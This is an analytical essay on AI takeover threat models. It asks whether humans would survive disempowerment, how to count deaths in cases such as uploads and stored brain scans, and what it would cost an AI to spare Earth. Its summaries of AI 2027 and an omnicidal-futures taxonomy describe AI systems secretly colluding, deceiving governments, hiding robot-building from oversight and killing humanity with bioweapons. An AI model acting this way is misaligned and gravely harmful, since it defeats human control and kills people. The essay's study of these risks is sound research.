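# Human survival without control after an AI takeover: forms, likelihood and effect on risk estimates

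## What an AI takeover is, and why survival is a separate question

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which misaligned AI systems, meaning systems whose aims seriously conflict with what their developers intended, gain effectively all power over civilisation. Some people who take the possibility seriously expect a takeover to end the human species. Others expect many people to survive it, perhaps in a protected habitat, or on an Earth that the AI systems leave alone while they take everything else. Disempowered survival means that humans survive a takeover but do not control their collective future. If humanity can never regain that control, the condition is called permanent disempowerment. Nobody has observed a takeover, so nearly every probability in this debate is a personal judgement.

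Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, defined AI takeover in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). Under his definition, the AIs must end up "egregiously going against the intentions of their developer", no other group of humans may control them, and they must seize effectively all the power of Earth-originating civilisation.

Greenblatt's definition excludes power that AIs acquire by paying or trading with humans, so long as the AIs largely keep their side of the deals. Suppose AI-run firms bought most of the world's land and industry from willing sellers and honoured the contracts. This would not be a takeover by his definition, even if humans owned very little afterwards. It would become one if the firms took possession and then broke the contracts. The definition also excludes power that AIs hold on behalf of some human group, so a general who seizes a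 country with an obedient robot army has carried out a coup rather than an AI takeover. Finally, it excludes futures in which digital post-humans (people whose minds run as software, for example) hold an appreciable share of power.

This definition excludes deals that the AI honours, which affects any survival estimate based on it. An AI that keeps honouring a deal is probably among the least likely to let the people it made the deal with die. The takeovers that fit the definition are therefore likely to be deadlier on average than the full range of futures in which AIs end up with most of the power.

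### Power and disempowerment

Philosophers use "power" in more than one sense. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, starts from "power-over". One party has power over another to the extent that it can get the other to do things the other would not otherwise do. This need not be harmful. A basketball coach, for example, decides who trains when and who plays where, with the team's consent and for the players' good. Bales calls power-over "domination" when it is illegitimate.

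"Power-to" is the capacity to do a broad range of things, and Bales concentrates on the capacity to build a flourishing life, with food, shelter, social ties and some meaning. Losing that capacity is incapacitation. He adds disenfranchisement, in which humanity as a species loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Humanity under a single cruel human dictator is not disenfranchised in this sense, because a human still makes those decisions.

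One party can gain power-to without another losing power. A researcher who discovers a cure for cancer gains wealth and options, and the patients gain options as well. Only domination requires a loser, because someone has to be dominated. It therefore doesn't follow that humans will lose power just because AI systems gain it. The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that money, energy and technology help with almost any goal, which is a reason to expect them to seek power-to.

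So inferring humanity's loss from AI's gain requires further premises, which Bales tries to spell out. An AI might want power over humans in order to use their labour, or to stop them from switching it off or building a competitor. Those motives exist only in what he calls a Goldilocks zone of capability, where the AI is strong enough to overpower people but weak enough to benefit from their work or be threatened by their resistance. Force would also have to serve the AI better than trade, which is far from obvious, because war uses up resources and humans would have AI systems of their own to fight with.

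Even without such a zone, an AI may take nearly all resources and leave humans without the means to live if its goals extend over very long times and very large scales, and if more is always better by those goals. It may do this even though humans neither threaten it nor offer it anything. Bales thinks the case for radical disempowerment is relatively strong if AI systems turn out like this. But he thinks the existing arguments that they will are speculative, and he guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably.

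In one of Bales's cases, humans survive with most of Earth's resources and run a flourishing society there, while AI systems hold the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it. The AIs might permit this out of some minimal concern for people, or because humans have weapons destructive enough to make Earth not worth fighting for. Nobody need be dominated or incapacitated, but humanity is still largely disenfranchised because it has no say in nearly everything the AI civilisation does. Bales leaves it somewhat open whether this counts as disempowerment, because he suspects the answer depends on how undesirable the arrangement is.

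He sets extinction aside in the paper but notes how it relates to disenfranchisement. People who care whether humanity continues now make many of the important decisions, and disenfranchisement makes extinction more likely by removing that safeguard. Extinction leads to disenfranchisement much more reliably, because people rarely influence events after they die.

Other writers use "disempowerment" for the whole range. The philosopher Leonard Dung has argued that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, and Leong (2024), in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, put Dung's paper up for discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. Dung gives extinction as an example of permanent disempowerment, and in the discussion he adds perpetual oppression. In both cases, humanity can never again determine its own future.

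Matthew Barnett objected in the same discussion that such a definition lumps together very different outcomes. In one, humans receive less than 1% of the world's income but live comfortably in absolute terms, and AIs mostly treat them decently. In another, AIs keep humans in lasting poverty and oppression. Barnett considers the first acceptable and more or less the default, and the second worse and less likely. He accused the paper of a motte-and-bailey, which means defending a modest claim and then drawing conclusions from a bolder one. In his view, Dung shows that something in the broad range could happen and then implies that it would be bad.

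Dung accepted that he could have explained the notion more clearly. He said that he had mainly meant oppression or extinction, and that the ambiguity affects only his premise that misaligned AIs would try to disempower humanity. A reader who expects AIs to compromise with people will find the comfortable outcome much more likely than the oppressive one. Barnett expects compromise, citing economic models in which rational parties do better by trading than by fighting, whether or not they share any values. Another participant, Wei Dai, replied that economists have not settled why wars happen, and that a war could start because the AIs put their chance of winning at 99% while the humans put their own at 50%, so that neither side offers what the other demands.

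Much of this dispute arises because people are discussing different events. If humans end up with 1% of income because AIs out-earned them and kept every agreement, no takeover has occurred by Redwood Research's definition, though humanity may well have lost its say over the future. Barnett's optimism about that world gives only weak support for optimism about a world in which AIs seized power.

### Existential catastrophe

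Existential catastrophe is the broadest term in the field, and from the beginning it has included outcomes that people survive. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defined existential risks as those that are both global and "terminal". Its examples of terminal outcomes include death, permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime prison sentence for an individual, and genocide and permanent enslavement for a whole people. *Existential Risk* (Bostrom, 2013) defines such a risk as one that threatens either the "premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or a drastic, lasting loss of the good future that such life could have had.

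The word "premature" is needed because, as Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, humanity will eventually go extinct whatever anyone does, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so extinction as such cannot be the catastrophe. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) sorts existential catastrophes by what becomes locked in: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation is intact but has little or no value.

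The common element is the permanent loss of most of humanity's long-term potential. By that standard, an existential catastrophe could leave a few million people living comfortably on a reservation, if the rest of the reachable universe were used for something worthless. Bostrom's phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" also allows for the reverse, in which humans die out but the potential survives. AI systems originate on Earth, so one could argue that this had happened if they replaced humanity and built something of great worth. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, makes a simpler distinction between dying and having a bad future. AI systems might take over without killing everyone, but humanity would still have given up control of its destiny.

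Whether humans are alive and whether they are in control are thus two questions, with four combinations of answers.

| | Humans control their collective future | Humans do not control it |
|---|---|---|
| Humans alive | No takeover. The future may still be terrible, for instance under a permanent human dictatorship. | Disempowered survival: people live in a habitat, or keep Earth while AI systems hold the galaxy. |
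| No human alive | Almost empty. Bales mentions one odd exception, in which AI systems carry out a plan that humans left behind. | Extinction, through a takeover or through something else, such as an asteroid. |

A completed takeover always ends in the right-hand column, and extinction always falls in the bottom row. The cell where they overlap also contains extinctions that no AI caused. Existential catastrophe includes parts of both rows and both columns: premature extinction, probably most cases in which humans survive but are permanently disempowered, and the worst futures under human control.

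### The chance of death, given a takeover

Forecasts in this area often combine a judgement about whether a takeover happens with a judgement about what follows if it does. The second is a conditional probability, which is the probability of one thing assuming another has occurred.

Take an invented forecaster who puts a takeover at 30% and thinks that, if one happens, there is a 40% chance that everyone dies. Out of 100 imagined futures, 30 contain a takeover; in 12 of those nobody is left, and in 18 somebody is. With a vertical bar for "given":

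P(takeover and extinction) = P(takeover) × P(extinction | takeover) = 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12

The 40% is the extinction share. A second forecaster might put a takeover at 15% and the extinction share at 80%, which also gives a 12% chance that a takeover wipes out humanity. The two forecasters agree on that figure, but the first thinks a takeover is twice as likely and sees an 18% chance of disempowered survival, while the second sees a 3% chance.

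The extinction share is not the chance that a given person dies. For that one needs expected fatalities, the probability-weighted average fraction of living people who die. If *s* is the extinction share, and *f* is the average fraction of people who die in those takeovers that leave survivors, then:

expected fatalities = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *f*

If the 30% forecaster thinks that half of all people die in the takeovers that leave survivors, expected fatalities given a takeover are 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.50, or 70%. Expected fatalities can't be lower than the extinction share, but they can be much higher. Suppose an AI would almost certainly take power by releasing an engineered plague that kills 90% of people, and then leave the rest alone. With *s* at 1% and *f* at 90%, expected fatalities are about 90%, but the species very probably survives. Greenblatt's guesses in the Redwood Research notes imply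 that expected fatalities are about twice the extinction share, where extinction means that a takeover leaves every human dead within 300 years.

### How the question became prominent

Much of the debate goes back to a 2023 exchange on LessWrong, a discussion forum. Soares (2023) argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI with no concern at all for humans would kill them, because it could use the energy in the biosphere and the sun and would not want to leave behind a species able to build a second superintelligence.

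Christiano answered in the comments that a takeover was reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, but that this was "more like a 50% than a 99% chance". He argued that sparing humanity would take so few of an AI's resources that the outcome depends on whether the AI cares about people even a tiny amount, which the post hardly discussed. Soares replied that he had meant to deal only with total indifference. He added that he was not claiming high confidence in ruling out a small future for humanity, such as on an asteroid turned into a computer or in an alien zoo. He had thought little about such possibilities because they matter so little to him compared with the loss of the cosmic endowment, all the matter and energy that a civilisation from Earth could ever use.

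Carl Shulman objected that most people care far more about whether they and their families will die than about who controls distant galaxies. He argued that telling them death is nearly certain, if the evidence doesn't support that, frightens them with something false. He compared it to climate activists claiming that a missed emissions target will soon kill everyone. Soares denied that he was misleading anybody. He agreed that people should not say "humanity will die" when they mean that humanity will be confined to the solar system with primitive technology, but he thought that outcome unlikely. Another reader, surprised that extinction was not the consensus, asked whether "P(doom)" meant an unaligned AI, everyone dying, or bad outcomes in general.

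In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greenblatt originally wrote his notes to argue that someone else's estimate of the deaths was too low, but he also thought they were relevant to the debate over the book. He finds it implausible that a takeover would be overwhelmingly likely to kill everyone. He also thinks this should change very little in practice, because a takeover that spared people would still disempower them and would probably make the long-run future much worse.

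Nesov (2025), in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, leans further towards survival. If the current course of AI development soon leads to AIs that can advance technology without human help, he thinks a likely result is that humanity survives and lives well, but with only a tiny fraction of the available resources. He does not offer this as reassurance, because humanity might have kept far more if it had waited to build such AIs, even for a thousand years.

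## Forms of survival without control, and which count as being alive

The tiny fraction of resources that Nesov expects humanity to keep could be a planet, a sealed building or some space on a computer. These outcomes differ in who is still alive, who decides how people live, and whether humanity can grow. Some are plainly survival, but others look more like death, and writers disagree about which outcomes count as survival.

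### People in bodies

In the mildest form, Earth stays habitable and everyone who lived through the seizure of power carries on where they were. Nobody selects the survivors. People may keep their own towns, laws and governments, while the AI systems decide where the border is and what can cross it. The population can grow until the planet is full. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Shulman told Soares that the survivors need not be confined to the solar system or to primitive technology, because an AI could avoid imposing either limit without giving up much.

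Even if AI systems kept off the land, Earth would stay habitable only if sunlight kept arriving and the heat and pollution from a fast-growing machine economy stayed within what people can bear. Christiano thinks such by-products are more likely to make Earth uninhabitable than a shell of solar collectors around the sun. This form of survival therefore requires AI systems to limit their own industry, at some loss to themselves.

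An AI that would not go that far might still put people in a shelter. In Redwood Research's notes, Greenblatt describes an AI that boils the oceans and destroys the biosphere but keeps humans alive inside one. The residents would depend on the AI for air, water and food, and would have nowhere else to go. Shulman pictures something like a retirement home, with several superintelligent AI police for every human and AI control of the local technical infrastructure. Life there could be comfortable, but the AI would choose the shelter's size, which would determine how many people survived to enter it and limit how far the population could grow afterward.

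In a small captive population, the keeper, which might be the AI itself or aliens who bought humans from it, chooses which individuals to keep and might also decide who has children. Everyone else dies. A zoo of 8,000, drawn from a population of eight billion, holds one person in a million, so expected fatalities are almost 100% even though the species survives. One participant in the 2023 discussion remarked that an alien zoo is pretty much equivalent to an AI taking the rest of the universe and leaving humans alone. That is a fair comparison of who holds the territory, but it leaves out the deaths.

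### A fixed allotment

AI systems might instead permanently assign humanity a fixed quantity of matter and energy. Soares's examples were a computer made from an asteroid and, with luck, a star. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* puts the number of galaxies within reach of a civilisation starting from Earth at about 4 billion, so even a whole galaxy would be one part in 4 billion of the total. If each galaxy had 100 billion stars, a single star would be one part in 4 × 10²⁰.

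Either would be enormous by present standards, and humanity could grow for a very long time before it filled a galaxy. According to Nesov, the ceiling would matter in two ways. First, a given amount of matter can do only so much computation, only so much matter fits around one star, and computation spread over several stars is slowed by the years that signals take to travel between them. People with a small allotment could therefore never develop into minds equal to the strongest AIs. Second, after the stars have burned out, resources everywhere will run down, and a small allotment will then support fewer people, or shorter lives, than a large one.

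Nesov thinks it plausible that humanity's allotment would be a share of the computing done throughout the reachable universe, rather than a territory of its own. The AIs would set the size of the share, but humans might govern themselves within it.

### People as data

An upload is a person's mind running as software from a detailed scan of the brain. If uploads count as alive, everyone the AI scans can live on, though the scan may destroy the body. The AI may scan people with or without their consent. Uploads could live for as long as the hardware runs, and could multiply if the AI gave them the computing power, but they could do very little without its permission. Nesov suggests that a superintelligence could make humanity harmless by denying it direct access to the physical world, and that this would not require any sinister change to how people think. In the 2023 discussion, he described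 a more limited version, a virtual world in a tiny corner of existence with no prospect of growth.

An AI could also scan everyone and store the scans without running them. Nobody would live or grow while the records were in storage. Nesov thinks the way to keep humanity that takes the fewest resources might be to digitise everyone at once, then upload them or rebuild their bodies when that is more convenient. Whoever holds the records decides whether to revive people, and in what surroundings. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would sell stored brain-states to alien trading partners, so the holder might not be the AI that made the records.

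In the least generous option, an AI keeps no scans, lets everybody die and later restarts humanity from genetic data. Children need a society to grow up in, so in Nesov's sketch AI systems pretend to be humans at first and use Internet archives to restore the culture. He expects that a superintelligence would actually simulate such a process and get a less clumsy result. Nobody alive today would survive, and the AI would choose which people to create, how many, and which parts of human culture to restore. The new humanity could then grow as far as its allotted resources allowed.

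The forms can also follow one another. An AI might scan everyone, store the records for a thousand years and then run them on an asteroid.

### What a well-kept humanity would lack

Nesov distinguishes two forms of disempowerment. In the first, which is his baseline outcome, humans permanently lose access to the stars, but their civilisation still develops in its own direction. In the second, AI systems shape human civilisation to suit their own preferences, manipulating people where necessary.

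He supports this by comparing humans with animals under human power. Species die out when preserving them takes substantial resources or is hard to coordinate. Farm animals suffer as a side effect of people extracting something from them. A technologically mature superintelligence would have no use for humans, so it would have no reason to run anything like a factory farm. It would need only a slight regard for humanity to keep people alive. Most humans would probably have comparable regard for an existing civilisation of intelligent octopuses, if protecting it were safe and took almost no resources.

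Nesov argues that an AI that has decided to keep humans has no reason to keep them in poor conditions. Disease, bad government and other things that make human life hard today are problems of knowledge and organisation, and a superintelligence has plenty of both. Matter and energy remain scarce for it. He therefore expects the survivors to have everything that their allotment can provide. He also expects the AI to leave some of their problems unsolved, since people need challenges of their own. He thinks a lack of resources is the only hardship that must remain, because it is the only one the AI could not remedy without giving up something it values.

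In his account, living under a superintelligence is not itself the loss. He assumes that if humanity has a future, it will be under superintelligent governance, even if people succeed completely in aligning AI. Such governance need not be coercive, and he compares it to physics, whose laws people obey exactly without their will being coerced.

A commenter on the post doubted that the survivors would get what they wanted. Jeff Bezos paid to have rocket engines from Apollo 11 raised from the ocean floor and gave them to the Smithsonian. Many people would value that, but they had no say in how he spent the money. The commenter argued that a generous AI might likewise give humanity nothing more than storage space for brain scans. Nesov replied that his claim was only about what happens within the resources already set aside for humanity.

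This reply leaves much of the objection unanswered. An AI could give humans a good life because doing so would take few resources, but an AI with a slight fondness for humans may not be fond of the things they care about in themselves. It might like their appearance or their approval, and would then keep them well by a standard they would not accept. Nesov thinks humanity could end up warped in ways people would not have wanted on reflection, but he considers this unlikely.

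### Rules for counting the living

The simplest rule is biological. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) counts humans as extinct when no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. A few hundred captives are enough to prevent extinction, and so is a population that can no longer have children, until its last member dies. The paper has separate endpoints for an irreversible collapse of civilisation, which some people may live through, and for permanent disempowerment, which can coexist with both survival and prosperity. Taken literally, the rule excludes uploads, so humans would be extinct if no human bodies remained, even if a billion contented minds were running on a computer.

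Greenblatt's rule in the Redwood Research notes depends on consent instead. He counts an upload as a death if the person would object to it on reflection, even if they object only to what happens to them afterwards, but not if they agreed to it or would be fine with it on reflection. For people who still have bodies, a change made without consent counts as death if they would consider it about as bad as dying, or if it turns them into an extremely different person. By this rule, if an AI rewired everyone's brain to be highly approving of it, everyone would count as dead even though their bodies were still alive.

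Greenblatt's 300-year test for extinction uses this sense of death and counts only deaths caused by the takeover. He does not count well-informed people who decide to stop living or who turn themselves into something very inhuman. He also sets aside humans whom an AI simulates or creates later, if they are not really downstream of people living now. It is unclear whether this covers people grown from stored genomes, since only their genes come from people living now.

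In 2023 Greenblatt used "kill" more narrowly. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he excluded an AI that cryonically preserves everyone's brain and revives people later, and one that lets everyone live a normal human lifespan but does not continue human civilisation beyond that. If the second AI prevents any more births, the last generation will die well within 300 years, and the takeover will be the reason nobody follows them. This is probably extinction under the later definition, but under the 2023 definition the AI has not killed anyone.

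Soares is stricter about resemblance. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans, but he does not count it as survival if the AI then builds an "optimized" facsimile, because the result would not be humanity. He compares this to people who preserve a natural environment but change it deeply, for instance by ending the suffering of wild animals or altering it to suit their own aesthetic taste.

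He also finds it plausible that aliens might restore the dead, or that someone might rescue them in a simulation. He calls these possibilities "exotic afterlives" and sees no need to mention them whenever he warns that people will die. He points out that most people say they believe in some afterlife and still warn their friends about lethal dangers.

Nesov distinguishes the fate of people now living from that of "the future of humanity", by which he means all the later developments and minds that originate in present human civilisation. In the distant future, this might include few biological humans or none. It excludes very alien AIs unless humanity, on reflection, would endorse them as a good part of itself. So he can say that if everyone now living is killed and humanity is later rebuilt from genetic data, the future of humanity is preserved.

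A forecaster can also group extinction with the survival of a tiny captive population. The two differ biologically, but if only one person in a million is kept alive, a reader's own chance of living is almost as low as if everyone died.

The table applies these rules to the cases where their verdicts differ. Few authors discuss every case, so some verdicts are inferred from an author's general definition.

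| Outcome | Counts as survival | Counts as death or extinction |
|---|---|---|
| A few thousand captives live and everyone else dies | Sienicki and Sienicki; also Redwood Research, though nearly all individuals have died | Any forecast that classes a tiny captive remnant with extinction |
| People live out their lives, but the AI allows no further births | Greenblatt in 2023: the AI has killed nobody | Sienicki and Sienicki, from the last death; probably Redwood Research |
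| Everyone uploads willingly and no bodies remain | Redwood Research; Nesov | Sienicki and Sienicki |
| The AI uploads everyone, and they would object on reflection | Nesov, for humanity's future | Sienicki and Sienicki; Redwood Research |
| The AI stores every brain and later revives the people | Greenblatt in 2023; Redwood Research, if the people are fine with it on reflection | Soares, who would call the revival an afterlife; Sienicki and Sienicki, while no living body exists |
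| The AI rewires every brain to approve of it | Sienicki and Sienicki | Redwood Research |
| The AI replaces people with an optimised facsimile | Sienicki and Sienicki, but only if the facsimile is still *Homo sapiens* | Soares |
| The AI lets everyone die and rebuilds humanity from genetic data and archives | Nesov, for humanity's future; Sienicki and Sienicki, once new humans are living | Nesov and Redwood Research, for everyone living now |

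Under all the rules, people count as alive if they live on an Earth that is still habitable, or in a roomy shelter where they keep their own minds.

### The race ending of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a fictional forecast from April 2025, contains several of these cases. It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, whose most advanced AI turns out to be misaligned. In the "race" ending, one of two, the company keeps using the AI. That AI's successor secretly makes a deal with a misaligned Chinese system, and the two persuade their governments to replace both systems with a new AI, Consensus-1, which inherits the aims of each.

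By late 2029 in the story, humans are alive and comfortable but have already lost control of their future. They are obsolete, and most either relax on a luxurious basic income or do jobs that no longer need them. Most diseases have cures, and poverty has ended. Everyone knows that the AIs could overpower humanity if they chose.

In mid-2030, Consensus-1 finds people are in the way of its factories and solar panels. It releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, lets them spread silently until almost everyone is infected, and then sets them off with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours. Drones kill the few survivors, such as sailors on submarines and people in bunkers. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies "for future study or revival".

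A footnote adds that this arguably means only a few people died, and repeats the word "Arguably". The few are presumably those whose brains the robots did not recover in time. Yet the summary on the AI 2027 website states that the bioweapon kills all humans. The death toll is either a few people or the whole species, depending on whether having one's brain scanned counts as survival.

By the biological rule, humanity is extinct once the drones have finished, unless the bioengineered human-like creatures on the remade Earth count as human. These creatures sit in office-like surroundings all day and excitedly approve of whatever the AIs are doing. The scenario likens them to corgis and humans to wolves. Many zoologists class dogs as a kind of wolf, so a biologist might argue that the creatures are a kind of human. Soares would clearly class them as optimised facsimiles, not surviving humans.

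The victims also count as dead under Greenblatt's later rule, at least for the time being. He describes an upload as digitising and emulating a brain, and Consensus-1 has only digitised the brains. It keeps the scans in a memory bank with genomes, as the "sole surviving artifacts of an earlier era". If it ran the scans within 300 years, and the people were fine with that on reflection, the event would not count as an extinction under his rule. His 2023 exclusion likewise covers only people whom the AI does revive, and the story ends without any revival.

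That memory bank holds more than the rebuilding Nesov sketches would require. By his account, the people of 2030 are dead, and the future of humanity depends on whether Consensus-1 ever uses the records. The creatures in the offices would hardly count as that future, since few humans would endorse them on reflection. A forecaster who classes a captive remnant with extinction does not have to consider this question, because Consensus-1 leaves no remnant.

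Another scenario shows why it matters when survivors are counted. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes two AI systems that announce they are the new government. Somewhat less than half of humanity accepts them, and a global war follows between those who accept and those who refuse. The survivors live pleasant, entertaining lives under AI control, and many fall in love with AI systems whose job is to placate them.

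Meanwhile the AI government secretly builds enough robots to run an economy without people. Nobody notices, because humans no longer have the power to investigate national security matters. Once the economy no longer needs people, the AIs harvest the biosphere, humans included, as fuel and building material for new machines.

A forecaster who judged the outcome ten years after that war might have recorded disempowered survival, perhaps even of the comfortable kind. Under Greenblatt's window, a harvest within 300 years counts as extinction and one in the 301st year counts as survival, but any such limit is arbitrary. The story also bears on Nesov's argument that an AI with no use for humans has no reason to treat them badly. In the story, people are killed because they stop being useful to AIs that never cared about them even slightly.

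### Whether a revived person is the same person

The footnote about only a few deaths relies on the view that a person whom an AI reconstructs from a scan would be the person who died, not somebody new with the same memories.

Nesov and a sceptical commenter argued about this in the comments on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, using the example of cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope that future technology can restore them. The commenter had decided against cryonics for himself. He observed that nobody can yet revive a frozen mouse, and he doubted that the structure left in a frozen brain would be enough to restart his first-person experience. He was willing to suppose that someone might recreate a mind that behaved approximately like his, but he saw no strong reason to want this, because he thought of such a person as a twin brother who had branched off from him unusually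 late.

Nesov counts a person as dead only when nobody could work out the mind from the remains, even with far better technology, a standard called information-theoretic death. He expects a superintelligence to infer the mind from the positions of the atoms in a frozen brain, rather than anyone thawing the brain and waking it up. He argues that even the smallest brain structures that matter, such as synapses, contain a great many atoms, that the brain probably stores information redundantly, and that language models keep working after many kinds of damage. He concludes that erasing every trace of a person would take a lot of deterioration, and that large-scale damage from ice crystals is probably irrelevant.

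These are good reasons to think that the information could survive, but the commenter was asking whether the result would be him, and no fact about synapses seems able to settle that. He partly shared this view, saying that nobody understands this side of reality well enough to judge confidently, and he acknowledged that his decision against cryonics might be a mistake.

Copying adds to the difficulty, because an AI that holds a scan can run it twice. Two people then remember the same childhood, and they cannot both be identical to the one who died, because they are not identical to each other. One response is that neither of them is the original. Someone who accepts this will think that everyone in *AI 2027* died, whatever Consensus-1 does with the records later. Another response is that people who hope to survive should not care about strict identity, and that it is enough for someone to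 continue their memories and character. Someone who holds this view can regard storage and revival as a way of surviving, though an odd one.

Greenblatt's consent rule avoids the need to choose between these views, because whether someone counts as surviving depends on what that person would be fine with on reflection. Suppose an AI kills and scans everyone, then revives them all as contented uploads. If 60% of people would accept this on reflection and 40% would regard the upload as a stranger (both figures are invented), expected fatalities are 40%. This is a strange result, since the same thing happened to everyone.

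It would also be hard to find out who belonged to which group. Only the uploads would be left to ask, and they would have a stake in the answer. An AI that could build them could also build them to approve. If it did, they would count as dead under Greenblatt's rule about changing a person's preferences without consent.

Stored people also depend on their keeper in a way that captives do not. Cryonics firms have to top up their vessels, which lose about 1% of their liquid nitrogen a day, and the commenter wondered who would do this during a long blackout, when the staff might be struggling to survive. An AI's memory bank might be much sturdier, but it would have to last until the AI chose to revive someone, and the AI's goals would have to keep favoring revival until then. Nesov expects humanity to be safe indefinitely, which relies on AIs being able to prevent unintended changes in their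 own values and those of their descendants.

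## What it would cost an AI to keep humans alive

Every form of human survival, from a habitable Earth to stored brain scans, requires an AI to give up something, such as some sunlight, a few weeks of growth or a little data storage. Astronomy and some guesses about AI-run industry give a rough idea of how much. Christiano and Greenblatt both estimate that it is a tiny fraction of what the AI stands to gain. But a small sacrifice protects people only if the AI has some reason to make it.

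### An AI that does not care at all

Soares's argument in *But why would the AI kill us?* is about an AI that does not care at all about humans or any other sentient life. More energy and matter would still help it with almost any goal it had, and the Sun is the obvious source of both. According to *On Eating the Sun*, a LessWrong post, the Sun holds the vast majority of the mass within 4 light-years of Earth. The next star, Proxima Centauri, is about 4.25 light-years away. Earth would freeze if the AI surrounded the Sun with a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of collectors that captures nearly all its light.

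Soares argues that an indifferent AI would harvest the biosphere for energy even though the Sun supplies far more, because it can harvest both and gains from the biosphere as long as it gets out more energy than it puts in. He says from memory that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. Even if the whole planet were that rich, burning the biosphere would yield only as much energy as ten days of the sunlight that reaches Earth. The Sun emits that much in all directions in less than half a millisecond. Before the AI had many collectors around the Sun, though, the extra fuel might speed up its work a little.

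The conclusion follows if more resources always serve the AI's goals better, if the AI is strong enough to take them, and if its goals give no weight to whether humans live. Soares assumes complete indifference and does not try to prove it in the post. The other reason he gives for an AI to kill people, the risk of a rival superintelligence, concerns the threat they pose rather than the resources they use.

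Whether an AI keeps humans alive depends on how much it would have to give up to do so, unless it gives humans no weight at all, in which case it would not accept even a small sacrifice.

### What a delay costs

An AI could build a Dyson sphere without using Earth for material. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out how a civilisation could send probes to every galaxy within reach, using technology compatible with known physics. Their plan is to take Mercury apart, beginning with one square kilometre of solar panels on its surface. Each batch of collectors powers the mining of material for the next, so the process speeds up. If it takes five years to turn rock into working collectors in the right orbit, as they assume, taking Mercury apart takes about 31 years, and most of the material is removed in the last four.

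Launching the probes would then take the swarm about six hours in the most demanding of their main cases. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so leaving a gap in the swarm to let this light through would add about ten microseconds.

The larger loss comes from slower growth at the start. The AI would build its first factories on Earth, where growing as fast as possible would produce enough heat and pollution to ruin the human habitat. If its economy doubled every month (an invented figure) and the AI kept it to half the size it could have reached on Earth before moving its industry into space, the AI would reach every later stage a month late.

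A month's delay matters to an AI with plans for billions of years because the expansion of space is carrying galaxies out of reach. The limit is the event horizon, which the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) defines as the distance light can travel from now until the end of the universe. Most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field have already crossed it. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calls the region inside the horizon the affectable universe, which has a radius of 16.5 billion light-years and contains about 20 billion galaxies. Nesov's figure of 4 billion galaxies is close to the 4.13 billion that Armstrong and Sandberg calculate for probes launched at 99% of the speed of light, counting only bright galaxies.

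The radius of the affectable universe shrinks by about one light-year each year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the fraction lost in a year is about three times the fraction by which the radius shrinks:

yearly loss ≈ 3 × 1 / 16,500,000,000 ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion, and Ord gives the same figure in *The precipice*. For any delay that is short compared with the age of the universe:

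fraction lost ≈ delay in years × 1 / 5,000,000,000

A year's delay therefore reduces the number of galaxies an AI could reach by one part in 5 billion, and a month's delay by one part in 60 billion. These proportions are about the same for any travel speed between 2% and 100% of the speed of light, although slower probes reach far fewer galaxies.

The losses from delay are huge in absolute terms. About three galaxies become unreachable every year, so a month's delay loses a quarter of a galaxy on average, or more than ten billion stars. An AI that cares nothing for humans has no reason to give up ten billion stars for them. But Ord thinks relative loss should usually guide a civilisation's plans, and he argues from this that humanity need not hurry into space. Waiting 50 million years would lose 1% of the reachable volume. A year's wait would be worthwhile if it made the spacecraft even one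 part in 5 billion faster.

Waiting also wastes starlight. A star like the Sun shines for about ten billion years, so if starlight were the only usable energy, a year's delay would lose roughly another ten-billionth of it. This loss may not matter much, because stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, and Ord points out that a civilisation might get far more energy from matter in other ways, such as by dropping it into black holes.

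These calculations assume the standard model of cosmology, in which dark energy keeps a constant density and the expansion of space keeps accelerating. Ord says the evidence does not yet exclude the alternatives. If the acceleration is a measurement error, or if dark energy eventually stops driving it, there is no finite limit on the number of galaxies a civilisation could reach, and an AI would lose much less by delaying. If dark energy becomes denser over time, the expansion could eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms. An AI would then have less time, so each month would be worth more to it.

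### The cost of each form of survival

In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guessed that killing humans would gain an AI between one trillionth and one billionth of its resources. He thought that keeping Earth liveable would delay its expansion by something "more like a month than a year". At Ord's rate, a trillionth corresponds to a delay of just under two days and a billionth to five years. Christiano's estimate of the delay falls within that range, so his two guesses are consistent.

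He pointed out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is only about $100 a year. This implies a world income of about $100 trillion a year, so other delays can be put on the same scale.

| Delay to the AI's expansion | Fraction of reachable resources lost | The same fraction of world income |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 1 in 1.8 trillion | about $55 a year |
| One month | 1 in 60 billion | about $1,700 a year |
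| One year | 1 in 5 billion | $20,000 a year |
| Five years | 1 in 1 billion | $100,000 a year |

Christiano also said that the views common at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares and Yudkowsky work, would imply a delay of hours or days. He finds those views implausible. But if AI-run industry grew as fast as they imply, protecting people would delay the AI even less, because it would complete each stage of growth sooner and lose less time by postponing one.

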